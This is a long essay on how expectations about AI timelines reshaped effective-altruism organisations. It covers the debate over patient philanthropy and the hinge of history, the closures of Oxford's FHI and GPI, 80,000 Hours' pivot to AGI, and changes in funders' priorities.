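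The note gives different advice to different people. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start working on takeover risk today should probably plan for short timelines. Funders should plan for dates nearer 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well within a year or two, and because a slower transition might include a long period in which they can hire AI researchers. People who want to improve the future that follows a successful transition should plan for timelines of ten years or more, because their work matters only if humanity avoids a takeover, which Forethought thinks is likelier with more time.

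Ord would also shift some effort toward later dates, at least among people who already work on AI. He thinks governments and academics do too little to prepare for an early transition, but suspects that the AI safety community has gone beyond hedging against one and is betting on it. He accepts that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, and thinks this sometimes outweighs the chance of finishing too late. The 2.3 threshold is much easier to believe for a safety researcher whose skills are scarce this year than for a donor who can't find good projects fast enough.

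### Spending now or saving

Donors can also practice patient philanthropy, which means investing money now to give away more later. In the talk *Philanthropy timing and the hinge of history*, Trammell (2020), an economist at the Global Priorities Institute, says whether to wait depends on the rate of return, the chance that the donor's values will change, and whether the present offers unusually good opportunities that will soon disappear.

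The case for waiting is strongest for longtermists. If civilization may last for billions of years, a delay of two centuries loses almost none of the future that a donor hopes to influence. MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, calculates that money growing at 5 percent a year above inflation would be 17,000 times larger after 200 years. If its return were one percentage point above economic growth, its share of the world economy would be seven times larger.

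A near transition changes the calculation even over much shorter periods. At 5 percent a year, a dollar becomes $2.65 after 20 years. If money is useless after the transition, the expected value of waiting is $2.65 times the probability that the transition hasn't happened by then. This is $1.78 if the annual hazard rate, h, is 0.02 and 36 cents if h is 0.10. Under these assumptions, waiting is worthwhile only if money grows faster than h, and the stock market's ordinary return falls between the two rates. But if half the value survives the transition, the expected value is $1.51 even when h is 0.10.

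Money would not necessarily lose value. MacAskill suggests in his 2025 post that AI-exposed shares could rise in value tenfold or more if transformative AI arrives within ten years. Donors could then buy large amounts of AI labor, but if a lock-in came soon after the transition, their new wealth might come too late to influence much. Forethought notes that shares in today's leading AI companies are a good investment mainly under short timelines, because over a longer period a downturn could lower their prices or competitors could overtake the companies.

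Donors can also invest in people. Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage others to donate, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Forethought puts EA's historical growth at 10 to 25 percent a year, so recruitment might be worthwhile even with h at 0.10 if growth stayed near the top of that range. But in 2025 MacAskill thought it was more urgent to make better use of the people and money EA already had, because recruitment and fundraising usually take years.

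One donor's best choice also depends on what others do. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) studies funders who care about the same public good but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, the more patient funders spend nothing early on and the less patient spend nothing later. The impatient funders gain by moving first, because they can spend everything on the early years and rely on the others to pay for the later ones. A donor who expects AI soon behaves much like an impatient one, so disagreement about dates could similarly lead some funders to spend quickly and others to hold back. This isn't necessarily wasteful, since it covers both short and long timelines, but the donors who hold back would bear the whole risk of being too late.

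### Is this the most influential time in history?

The strongest reason for a longtermist to spend now would be that the present is the best time there will ever be to influence the future. The philosopher Derek Parfit held a similar view and called our time the "hinge of history." To make the idea useful for donors, MacAskill measures how influential a time is by the expected good that a given amount of money or labor can do when people spend it directly instead of investing it. He assesses the claim that we are among the very most influential people out of the astronomical number who will ever live.

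Two views could support that claim. On the Time of Perils view, humanity can now destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power or spread to other planets. On the Value Lock-In view, people will soon develop a technology, most likely AI more capable than humans, that lets whoever is alive at the time impose their values on the rest of the future.

MacAskill argues that both require us to believe something very unlikely. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that someone picked at random is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, it is one in a hundred million, about the odds of winning a lottery. Raising that chance to one in ten would take evidence that favors the claim by ten million to one. A well-run medical trial with a result at the usual threshold of statistical significance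 favors its claim by about three to one, and the arguments about AI are informal. MacAskill thinks the belief that we live at the hinge is more likely to come from an error in our reasoning. People easily exaggerate the importance of their own time. In ancient China, for example, Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals because it was "the one moment in 10,000 ages."

He also argues from history that a well-educated European in 1600 would have done better to pass money on to us, because that person knew nothing of most threats to humanity's survival and had moral beliefs we now reject. If knowledge keeps growing, we should probably pass our money on too.

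The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, also of the Global Priorities Institute, rejects both arguments. In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2022), he observes that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes humanity will survive to have an astronomical number of descendants. Parfit considered our time decisive because humanity might not survive it. If the claim were true as MacAskill states it, preventing extinction would not be urgent, since survival would already be certain.

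The probability that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential changes a great deal once the size of the future is uncertain. If N is the number of future people in millions, the correct procedure is to calculate 1/N for each possible future and average the results, weighted by their probabilities, rather than divide 1 by the expected value of N. Mogensen supposes a 10 percent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. In that case the probability is 1 in 7,700, which contributes 1 in 77,000 to the average. The average is therefore at least about thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion, whatever happens in the other 90 percent of cases.

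Raising the hinge claim's probability from one in 77,000 to one in ten would still take evidence that favors it by roughly 8,500 to one, far more than a single trial provides. Mogensen's correction doesn't prove the claim, but it removes MacAskill's reason for thinking that almost no argument could be strong enough to support it.

Mogensen questions where the historical argument draws the line between spending and investing. MacAskill counts time spent on increasing the number of altruists as investment, yet he seems to count efforts to change a society's values as spending. If investment meant using resources now to benefit the distant future, longtermists would be investing by definition and would have no choice to make between the two. Direct spending may do more good now than it did in 1600, but the same is probably true of investment. If both have improved equally, the historical trend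 gives no reason to prefer saving.

MacAskill accepts that donors should compare the present with periods to which they can pass money, perhaps the next thousand years, rather than with all of time. If transformative AI is near, the important comparison may be with the next 20 years. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a later post in favor of saving, concedes that there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. MacAskill's own practical outlook has changed a lot since 2020, when he concluded that impartial altruists should generally invest their resources. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that he had "really changed" his view on AI timelines and took human-level AI within three to five years seriously.

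## Why did the Oxford institutes close?

Much of the debate about patient philanthropy and the hinge of history took place at two Oxford institutes. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on April 16, 2024, and GPI closed at the end of July 2025. EA was turning toward AI at the time. GPI may have closed because shorter AI timelines made its broader research look less worthwhile, but there is no direct evidence of this. That explanation doesn't fit the dates for FHI.

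### FHI turned to AI early

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with three years of funding from the IT entrepreneur James Martin. The fullest account of its history is its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024). Sandberg worked there from January 2006 until it closed. In the early years he and his colleagues worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement, such as improving memory or intelligence. They liked to take up a neglected subject, show that progress on it was possible, and leave it to others once it was established.

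AI became one of these subjects around 2010. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. FHI hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and in 2017 it started an AI governance program that became its largest team. By the time ChatGPT appeared, FHI had been working on AI for more than a decade, so shorter timelines should have made its work seem more valuable to funders.

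Funders valued the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant came from what was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff. It never spent a large part of the 2018 grant, because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped FHI from hiring.

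### The freeze

According to Sandberg, the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising starting in 2020. This was two years before Cotra shortened her timelines and before most of the changes in opinion that followed ChatGPT.

The hiring freeze was especially damaging to FHI because the institute constantly needed new people. Oxford makes it nearly impossible to fire people, so FHI hired researchers for two or three years at a time and offered an extension to perhaps 30 percent of them. If an institute with 40 people on three-year contracts stopped hiring and extended 30 percent of the contracts, it would have 12 people left after three years. FHI negotiated occasional exceptions to the freeze, but by June 2022 its headcount was back to its 2017 level, according to *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a book chapter for which the journalist Tom Ough interviewed many former staff.

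As part of this decline, the AI governance team left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg writes that it left to escape the faculty's restrictions.

Staff had complained about the university's procedures for years. One administrator jokingly defined "the Oxford" as the work of reading and writing 308 emails, which was what it took to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Some delays had more serious consequences. Jan Kulveit led a COVID-19 forecasting project at FHI during the first wave of the pandemic and wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, but the extension never happened because the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have gone to outside software engineers.

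In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, found out in March 2024, when a university IT worker came to his desk to tell him that the institute was closing and he would have to return his computer.

### What each side has said

Oxford has said very little about why it closed FHI. In its statement to journalists, which Ough prints in full in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the university said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close the institute after doing so. It also acknowledged FHI's contribution to its field. Bostrom told Ough that the university had told him, more specifically, that it lacked the operational bandwidth to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

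In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) attributed its difficulties to "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. Sandberg's report more harshly describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy." But Sandberg also accepts some of the blame. He writes that FHI invested too little in university politics, kept an informal structure for too long as it grew, and several times made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of the university because it misjudged how people would react.

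Other former staff agree that FHI contributed to its own problems. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped run the institute, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative." Some of the offenses were trivial. Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and traveled without risk assessments, and the faculty once had to keep paying for a guest's SIM card that FHI had forgotten to cancel. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's program for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there, and Bostrom thinks it set the institute back by about a year.

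These quarrels stemmed from a difference in what the two organizations wanted from research. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world." FHI also employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Its work on AI widened the gap by attracting money and staff that a philosophy faculty was badly equipped to manage. AI probably contributed to the closure indirectly, through the institute's growth, rather than through a decision that its other research no longer mattered.

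In January 2023, Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996, along with an apology, because he had learned that a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him for several months. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Since the faculty decided against renewing the contracts soon afterward, people have wondered whether the two were connected. Bostrom asked, and says the university told him they were not. The freeze was already more than two years old when the email came out, so the scandal can't have started the decline. It could have used up any remaining goodwill, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

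FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had planned to give large sums to longtermist projects, collapsed in late 2022. But FHI's closure can be explained without the collapse, because FHI was not short of money. It lacked permission to hire.

Most of the evidence comes from FHI's side. Sandberg warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete, and Ough relied largely on former staff because the university would not answer his detailed questions and the faculty's chair declined to comment. The magazine that published Ough's first article also receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest funder. Some of what staff believe is therefore only suspicion, including the idea that the faculty was trying to throttle the institute. But Oxford's reported reason and FHI's own explanation both concern administration, though they differ on who was at fault.

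Looking for a way out, FHI's leaders considered handing management to a chief executive while Bostrom kept control of research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, or leaving the university. They also asked Open Philanthropy to make the case to the vice-chancellor for giving FHI more autonomy. Staff say Oxford did not take this well. Many at FHI valued the connection with Oxford too much to leave, although the AI governance team had shown that leaving could work. Bostrom has since said he wishes he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020.

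### Where FHI's people and ideas went

Many of FHI's researchers went on to work on AI. Toby Ord and Fin Moorhouse joined Forethought, and Eric Drexler kept working on AI governance and strategy. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI. Others had already gone to AI companies, think tanks and governments. Sandberg kept the widest range of interests and joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm, where he could keep studying the physical limits of what civilizations can achieve.

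Ough reports that Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia* may be his last, because books take years and Bostrom thinks shorter projects make more sense with AGI approaching. Ord came to a different conclusion about books, as the previous section explained. In both cases, AI timelines affected what the researcher chose to do next, not whether the institute survived.

Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty of Philosophy, promising "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. None of FHI's staff moved to it. Ough is guessing that the lab was meant to replace FHI, but its creation suggests that the faculty did not object to big questions about AI in themselves.

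### GPI's work and its turn toward AI

GPI belonged to the same faculty and, like FHI, had offices in Trajan House, a building on the edge of Oxford that also housed several EA organizations. In a book published the year GPI closed, Ough cited it as proof that an unusual institute could survive at Oxford. He thought it was "less zany" than FHI and easier for other academics to understand, because its researchers wrote papers for ordinary journals in philosophy and economics.

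The Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI* describes seven years of work, including 20 academic workshops, two series of memorial lectures, and a summer fellowship for early-career researchers. Graduates of GPI's predoctoral program in economics went on to universities such as Stanford, MIT and the London School of Economics. Staff published books on moral uncertainty and longtermism, as well as many papers, including the exchange between MacAskill and Mogensen about the hinge of history.

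AI was a small part of this at first. The economist Eva Vivalt succeeded Greaves as director, and her *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* put decision-making under uncertainty first, followed by more empirical research and a larger network of economists. AI appeared under the fourth of five headings, after psychology, and she planned only to look into whether GPI could contribute anything useful.

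In late 2024, GPI published new research agendas in philosophy, economics and psychology. By then it had hired people to work on AI and on psychology, and both subjects were much more prominent in the agendas. The table uses GPI's publication list as a rough measure of this change. It counts each dated paper once and leaves out books and the sections on animal welfare and effective giving.

| Year on GPI's list | Papers | On AI or digital minds | Share |
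|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 21 | 1 | 5% |
| 2023 | 22 | 1 | 5% |
| 2024 | 56 | 17 | 30% |
| 2025 | 32 | 12 | 38% |

Three more AI papers are listed as forthcoming. The 2024 count is somewhat misleading because the list dates each paper by its latest version. Trammell's paper on patient funders and Mogensen's reply to MacAskill both appear under 2024, although earlier versions circulated in 2021 and 2022 respectively. The rising share of AI papers is better evidence of a change in interests, since the dating affects papers on every subject.

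Much of the new work was about digital minds, AI systems that might be conscious or deserve moral consideration. Other papers were about how to design an AI agent that lets people shut it down. GPI's list also includes Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, so the institute had not simply adopted the view that an intelligence explosion was coming. Most of the AI papers in 2025 were psychology papers, including studies of whether people are reluctant to harm AI and what they believe about its capacity for experience.

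### Why GPI closed

GPI gave no reason for closing. In its final notice, it added only that a community of interested researchers would continue to explore many of its questions.

Funding was the first explanation people offered, even before the closure. When the new agendas came out, a commenter suggested that GPI was short of money and had cut its programs as a result. Vivalt replied that she was resigning for personal reasons and that Adam Bales, a philosopher at GPI who wrote about AI takeover, would be acting director. She agreed that the funding environment was "not as free as it was previously" and that this called for different decisions on the margin, but she rejected the rest of the explanation. Open Philanthropy was not the institute's only funder, she wrote, and one grant could pay for work many years ahead, so the dates of grants were a poor guide to how much money GPI had. GPI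 had decided to run its fellowship for PhD students less often because it took a lot of researchers' time and most of the benefit came from the few strongest participants.

Open Philanthropy had made two more grants to GPI after its February 2023 support, totalling £2,395,000, to cover operating costs. It counted them as part of its work on global catastrophic risks. GPI's largest known supporter was therefore still funding it after 2022, but the grants don't show whether it was willing to fund the years after 2025. A funding decision might have ended GPI, since Vivalt was describing the situation months before the closure and could speak only for her time as director.

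EA organizations have sometimes been open about the role donors played in a closure. *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* explains that the board of Effective Ventures, a charity that had also handled money for GPI, decided to sell the venue near Oxford after hearing from its major donors. GPI published no similar account of its own closure.

The university may instead have been responsible for GPI's closure. GPI belonged to the faculty that had closed FHI 15 months earlier, and it faced the same hiring rules. But it had avoided FHI's worst problems and could still recruit during FHI's hiring freeze. Nobody has reported a dispute like the one that ended FHI.

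Departures are better documented. Greaves had stepped down as director, Vivalt resigned less than a year before the institute closed, and MacAskill was working at Forethought by 2025. A small institute may struggle to replace people like these, especially if it has only an acting director. But people may also leave because they expect an institute to close, and the public record doesn't show whether the departures or that expectation came first.

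AI timelines could have mattered regardless of GPI's choice of topics, because much of its strategy was slow. It encouraged students to enter academic careers and hoped that they would later do global priorities research at other universities, where Vivalt expected most of GPI's impact to come from. A PhD in economics commonly takes six years. If transformative AI arrives at a rate of 2 percent a year and makes the training useless, a student who starts now has an 89 percent chance of finishing before it arrives. At a 10 percent rate, the chance is 55 percent, and the student's most productive years as a professor would come later still. A donor or researcher who came to expect transformative AI soon would have had a good reason to prefer faster work.

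That argument shows why someone might have closed GPI, or left it, because of timelines, but there is no evidence that anyone did. Vivalt's reply in late 2024 instead described an institute that expected to have its effect through academics elsewhere and saw their growing share of the research as a sign that the field had matured. GPI could also respond to shorter timelines without closing, and by 2025 more than a third of its new papers were about AI.

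## Which organizations moved to AI, and what did they give up?

GPI added AI to a broad research program over several years, while 80,000 Hours changed direction in a single announcement. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI first among the world's problems since 2016, but its podcast, articles and job listings still covered many others. In March 2025 it said it would focus its new work on helping the world make a safe transition to AGI.

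80,000 Hours gave three reasons for its shift in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). It believed that AGI by 2030 had become plausible, that people could still influence how it arrived because governments and companies hadn't yet settled the laws and norms around it, and that 80,000 Hours could help more people do so. Of these, the expected date had changed most. If the laws and norms will be fixed within several years, late advice about AI careers loses much of its value.

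The staff began choosing what to work on by asking, "How much does this work help make AI go better?" rather than how closely a topic was related to AI. Work on pandemics or nuclear weapons can pass this test, because both dangers matter in a world where AI is advancing quickly. Other cases were harder to judge, such as when to invite a podcast guest who had little to say about AI but would attract a large audience.

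### What stopped and what stayed

The effect on each 80,000 Hours program depended on how much staff time its non-AI work took. Writing an article about global health leaves a writer less time to write about AI, whereas adding a global health job to a list takes little time. The organization gave details in its replies to comments on the announcement.

| Program | What changed | What stayed |
|---|---|---|
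| Website | Almost no new articles on topics that don't bear on AGI | Old articles, shown less prominently |
| Podcast | About 80 percent of episodes on AI over the next two years, up from 12 of 38 in 2024 | An occasional episode on other subjects |
| Job board | Less time spent finding jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change | Jobs in those areas, with a higher bar |
| Advising | More outreach to people who could soon work on AI safety | Calls with people in other fields, though AI already had priority |

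The main thing 80,000 Hours gave up was therefore new research. It said it would do "little to no investigation" into careers outside AI and would do less to build the EA community. Its articles on factory farming and global health are still online, but they will go out of date if nobody revises them. 80,000 Hours kept the career guide, a general introduction to choosing a job that does good, because the text was nearly ready and the organization had a book deal. Penguin Random House scheduled the new edition for May 2026, with two added chapters on AI.

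### What the results show so far

80,000 Hours' review of 2023 to mid-2025 came out six months after the announcement, so most of its figures describe the organization before the change. From 2022 to 2024, staff grew by 53 percent and spending rose from $6.7 million to $10.4 million, while the time people spent with its content grew by 30 percent. When the review appeared, viewing time for 2025 had already more than doubled the 2024 total, mainly because of a new video channel about AI. The channel's first long video, about the *AI 2027* scenario, had 5.1 million views.

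Viewing time is a poor measure of career changes, though. 80,000 Hours suspects that its YouTube audience may be less engaged than its other listeners. It spent $4.8 million on online ads and sponsorships over two and a half years, then cut back because the ads and sponsorships weren't attracting enough promising people for the money.

Headhunting comes closer to the goal, since it ends with someone in a job. 80,000 Hours paused its headhunting service in 2021, partly because early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective. It restarted the service in 2023, partly because it now expected transformative AI sooner and wanted programs that worked faster. Headhunting has a shorter payoff delay than advising, because a list of candidates can fill a job within months, while advice to a student may take years to matter. In 2025 the team used a language model to draw up the lists, which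 cut the human work on a search from 2–5 hours to as little as 5 minutes. It later put more effort back into searches that people run with AI assistance, after deciding that a few excellent searches were worth more than many good ones.

De Santis (2026), in *80 000 hours is hiring for 6 roles*, reports that the service has helped place more than 40 people since 2025 and ran 187 searches for 79 organizations in the latest quarter. She adds that about half the people hired in its searches were never in its database. The job board has a longer record. According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026), a survey of 91 employers found about 181 new placements. At the 45 employers whose answers were usable, the board supplied about a fifth of the top candidates. It also sent more weak applicants than in 2024.

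Judging by these numbers, 80,000 Hours now seems useful to organizations working on AI. But 80,000 Hours warned that the 2025 review was skewed positive because problems are harder to describe briefly. The figures also don't measure how many people would once have found work in global health or animal welfare through the site and no longer do, which is the loss that critics of the pivot worried about most.

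By the spring of 2026, 80,000 Hours had committed more firmly to AI. It describes its focus as existential-scale problems created by advanced AI, such as systems that seek power, extreme concentration of power among humans, and biological threats that AI makes worse (80,000 Hours, 2026). It had about 50 staff, and Koehler (2026), who works there, wrote that it was trying to "scale up significantly."

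Its AGI forecast, however, had moved later. After January 2026 it replaced "AGI by 2030" in the online announcement with "within the next decade," and said it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, with neither period above 50 percent. A slightly later date doesn't clearly weaken the case for the pivot. It makes the work less urgent, but it also gives a student who takes the advice more time to become useful.

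### The critics

In the 2024 EA Survey, 59 percent of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved in EA, a larger share than for any other source. Many people came to the site for general career advice and only later learned how EA compares causes. If the site is mostly about AI, people who care about poverty or animals may leave before they learn this. One critic, who works on AI full time, cited survey results in which about 30 percent of people in EA, most of whom had a top cause other than existential risk, said they wouldn't have joined if EA hadn't focused on their top cause.

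The narrower focus could even turn away people who would later support AI work. Another commenter found 80,000 Hours while searching for ways to do good with his career, and thought he would have skipped a site about AI. He went on to translate the 80,000 Hours guide into French, and a few years later he gave the largest share of his donations to AI.

Staff conceded much of this. Chana Messinger, who runs the video team, called the loss of newcomers "definitely a hit" but thought the change was worth it. She argued that AI no longer seems abstract to people who use it every day. Others hoped that urgency would attract older people whom the previous message hadn't reached. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, said the organization's purpose was to solve pressing problems, not to bring people into EA. Nick Laing, one of the critics, answered that it plays an enormous role in bringing people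 into EA whatever its purpose. The survey supports Laing about the past, but it doesn't show how many of the people who came through the organization would have found EA another way.

Several commenters wanted 80,000 Hours to put its AI work under a new name and keep the old one for general advice. Arden Koehler replied that the staff had considered a separate website, perhaps called "10,000 Hours," but not a separate organization. They thought they didn't have time to build one, and they wanted their main site to say honestly what they believed was most important.

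One commenter argued that 80,000 Hours should give career advice across all causes, because EA needs an organization that does so and 80,000 Hours is the best candidate. Another replied that EA also needs an excellent source of advice on AI careers right now, and that 80,000 Hours is the best candidate for that too. Which role it should take depends on which gap someone else could fill sooner. Probably Good offers advice on a range of causes and Animal Advocacy Careers covers one, but both are much smaller and neither has 80,000 Hours' reputation. If AGI is likely within a decade, I expect a new AI organization would spend too much of that time finding an audience, so 80,000 Hours' choice to focus on AI seems reasonable on its own assumptions.

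The case for dropping other causes almost completely is weaker. In 2025, 80,000 Hours explained that it didn't have enough writers to cover AI well. It has since hired three more writer-researchers, and one or two people could keep the most-used articles on other causes current. 80,000 Hours would presumably answer that those people would do more good writing about AI, but that is true only if AI is a much more important cause than the others.

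The way 80,000 Hours announced the change also caused resentment. In *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, a student who writes as BiologyTranslated complained about the lack of public consultation or warning. Many introductory courses depend on 80,000 Hours' articles, and the student had moved from clinical medicine toward biosecurity after browsing its list of problems. One commenter replied that a few months' notice would have softened the shock but changed little else. Another replied that influential people in EA had favored AI for years, so the pivot only made this official and let newcomers judge it for themselves. BiologyTranslated found the second reply partly convincing but still thought that notice would have given groups like Probably Good time to prepare.

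One reader asked 80,000 Hours to commit to returning to its broader work if yearly investment in AI fell below a stated figure or models missed a stated benchmark by 2030. In 2025 the organization instead said it would look for signs that the plan was failing, though it would need strong reasons to change course. In its 2026 strategy, it said it would change course if AI stopped being the most pressing problem, but gave no test for deciding when that had happened.

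A good test of whether the bet on AI has failed would be hard to write. AI has done much better on benchmarks since 2025 than most forecasters expected, and that could continue even if AGI is decades away, so a test based on benchmarks might never trigger a return. A test based on investment could be triggered by a recession that had little to do with AI. But without any test, the people who made the bet, along with staff they hired to work on AI, will decide whether it has failed. 80,000 Hours kept its strategy when it revised a sentence to push back its AGI date in early 2026.

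### Splitting off a team

In 2023, Rethink Priorities, which studies several causes, created the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) as a separate home for its AI work and left its other work in place. Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* describes the institute's mission as reducing the risks of the most advanced AI systems. IAPS publishes research, writes quick briefings when decision-makers need them, and helps people enter the field. Open Philanthropy's program on advanced AI gave it $2.9 million for salaries and other running costs.

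IAPS has its own name and agenda but isn't a separate legal organization. IAPS said in 2026 that Rethink Priorities was still its fiscal sponsor, meaning that the charity provides its legal status and receives its grants. Rethink Priorities' operations staff also run IAPS's administration, and IAPS answers to Rethink Priorities' board. The young institute therefore doesn't have to build its own finance department, but it is vulnerable if Rethink Priorities gets into trouble.

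The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) separated more completely from Oxford when it left in 2021. It gave up its formal place at the university, but leaving allowed it to continue after FHI closed.

Moving AI work into a separate organization harms the other causes less than pivoting the whole organization does. Rethink Priorities didn't have to tell its animal welfare researchers that their subject now came second, and readers interested in animals could still go to the same place. The split worked because AI policy researchers can do their jobs without the animal welfare team. At 80,000 Hours, the same writers, podcast and website served every cause, so an AI spin-off would have had to take part of the existing audience or start with none.

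### Staying broad

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs EA's main conferences and online forum, didn't follow 80,000 Hours. Its "principles-first" approach promotes ways of thinking, such as caring about how many beings a problem affects and changing one's mind when the evidence changes, and lets people draw their own conclusions about causes. CEA's chief of staff responded to the 80,000 Hours announcement by saying this approach hadn't changed. CEA would still judge itself by its effect on the world, and it thought it could have the most impact by increasing the number of people who act on EA principles. The chief of staff expected CEA to fill some of the gaps that 80,000 Hours left, and described 80,000 Hours' pivot as an example of those principles in practice.

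Staying broad keeps EA open to people who doubt that AGI is near, and leaves it better off if they are right. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill agrees with the principles-first approach but worries that in practice it can become an excuse to keep the same causes. A group that follows evidence should expect its priorities to change when the world does. He compares the right attitude to that of Y Combinator, which will invest in startups in any industry. Over half the companies in its winter 2024 group worked on AI, because it expected to make money there. By this standard 80,000 Hours is as principles-first as CEA, and the two disagree about what each should do with its resources.

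The broad approach may be less broad than it seems. A commenter replying to BiologyTranslated claimed that many editions of the EA handbook had used their introductions to other causes to argue for AI. If that is right, people who want a neutral introduction had less to lose than the critics of 80,000 Hours suppose. The commenter also preferred an organization that states its view openly to one that only appears neutral.

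### Campus groups

University groups face the same choice with far fewer resources. They have long introduced students to EA through discussion courses, and some ended the course by encouraging everyone to apply for a call with an 80,000 Hours adviser. An organizer at the University of Chicago said the pivot would probably end this practice. The group's leaders already felt uneasy about presenting the calls as suitable for every career. A former organizer there was sorry to lose them, because personal advice was a strong incentive for students and the application made them think carefully about their plans. 80,000 Hours suggested giving students a choice of advisers and keeping the career guide on the reading list, with a warning about its focus.

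According to MacAskill, AI safety groups are often replacing EA groups on campus. He thinks this is probably a mistake, at least at its current scale, though he says he doesn't know the details of local groups and gives no figures. His main argument is that a typical student needs three years of preparation before contributing to AI safety. That delay matters more now than when he made the argument. A student who joins now will be ready in late 2029, and on Halstead's August forecast there is only about a 40 percent chance that AI will still be unable to replace a leading company's software engineers by then.

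That wouldn't make a new safety researcher useless, but it is a reason to teach students about more than safety. MacAskill would have them learn about other questions that AI raises, such as what rights AI systems should have. Some of these questions will still matter after people have solved the problem of controlling AI or failed to, and they matter more if AI arrives slowly. College is also one of the few times when people can spend months on a strange idea.

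Students who take this advice will also face delays. MacAskill concedes that these fields still have few organizations or training programs, so most people would have to start in another career and switch later. AI safety has fast-growing fellowships and employers who want to hire. He considers this boom the best argument against him, since a campus with only an EA group might miss the students drawn to AI safety. He would like universities to have both kinds of group where possible, with shared events, and wants the safety groups to cover more subjects. If only two or three students are willing to organize, they will have to pick one. A safety group makes more sense if its members are graduate students who could start work within a year, and an EA group makes more sense if most of them are 18.

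## How did funders respond?

Organizations that work on global priorities depend on a handful of donors, and they lost one of the largest in late 2022, when FTX collapsed and its fraud came to light. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had set up the Future Fund to pay for work on AI, pandemics and other catastrophic risks. It had quickly become a major funder, often of organizations that Open Philanthropy also supported. After the collapse, some grantees never received money they had planned around, and others had to give money back.

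Open Philanthropy helped some of these grantees and called the gap "sizable" but gave no figure. It also had less money itself. Most of its funds come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's shares fell, and by early 2024 the assets had recovered about half of the loss.

Funders had less money, which was a reason to fund fewer projects. But the loss of the Future Fund was also a reason to move money toward catastrophic risks, because good projects there were now unfunded. If two funders together pay for the best 20 projects in a field, an extra dollar goes to the twenty-first. If one funder then leaves and the other can afford only ten, the extra dollar goes to the eleventh, which is probably a better project.

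Open Philanthropy reviewed how it divided its money between catastrophic risks and Global Health and Wellbeing, a portfolio that includes farm animals. It decided to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years if it could find good enough projects. It cut its donations to the charities GiveWell recommends to $100 million a year, the 2020 level, but planned to maintain or increase its own health and animal programs. It cited its smaller assets, the loss of the Future Fund and the surge of public interest in AI. It thought it was now clearer that AI would have a vast effect within a few decades, but it didn't cite a change in its AI timelines.

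Open Philanthropy's grants for catastrophic-risk work barely grew at first. During 2023 it mostly hired staff for those programs. It also came to regret having helped pay for Wytham Abbey when FTX had made money look plentiful, and it asked Effective Ventures to sell the venue.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave several small areas and, by default, not enter new ones in the near term. The areas it left made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one program, so the cut was probably under $40 million a year.

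The change was small for Good Ventures but large for groups with few other donors. According to a comment in *Has your organisation lost funding*, an EA Forum thread, grants for farmed invertebrates and wild animals had supported much of Rethink Priorities' work over the previous 18 months. Another grantmaker, the Navigation Fund, agreed to fund the insect work through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding.

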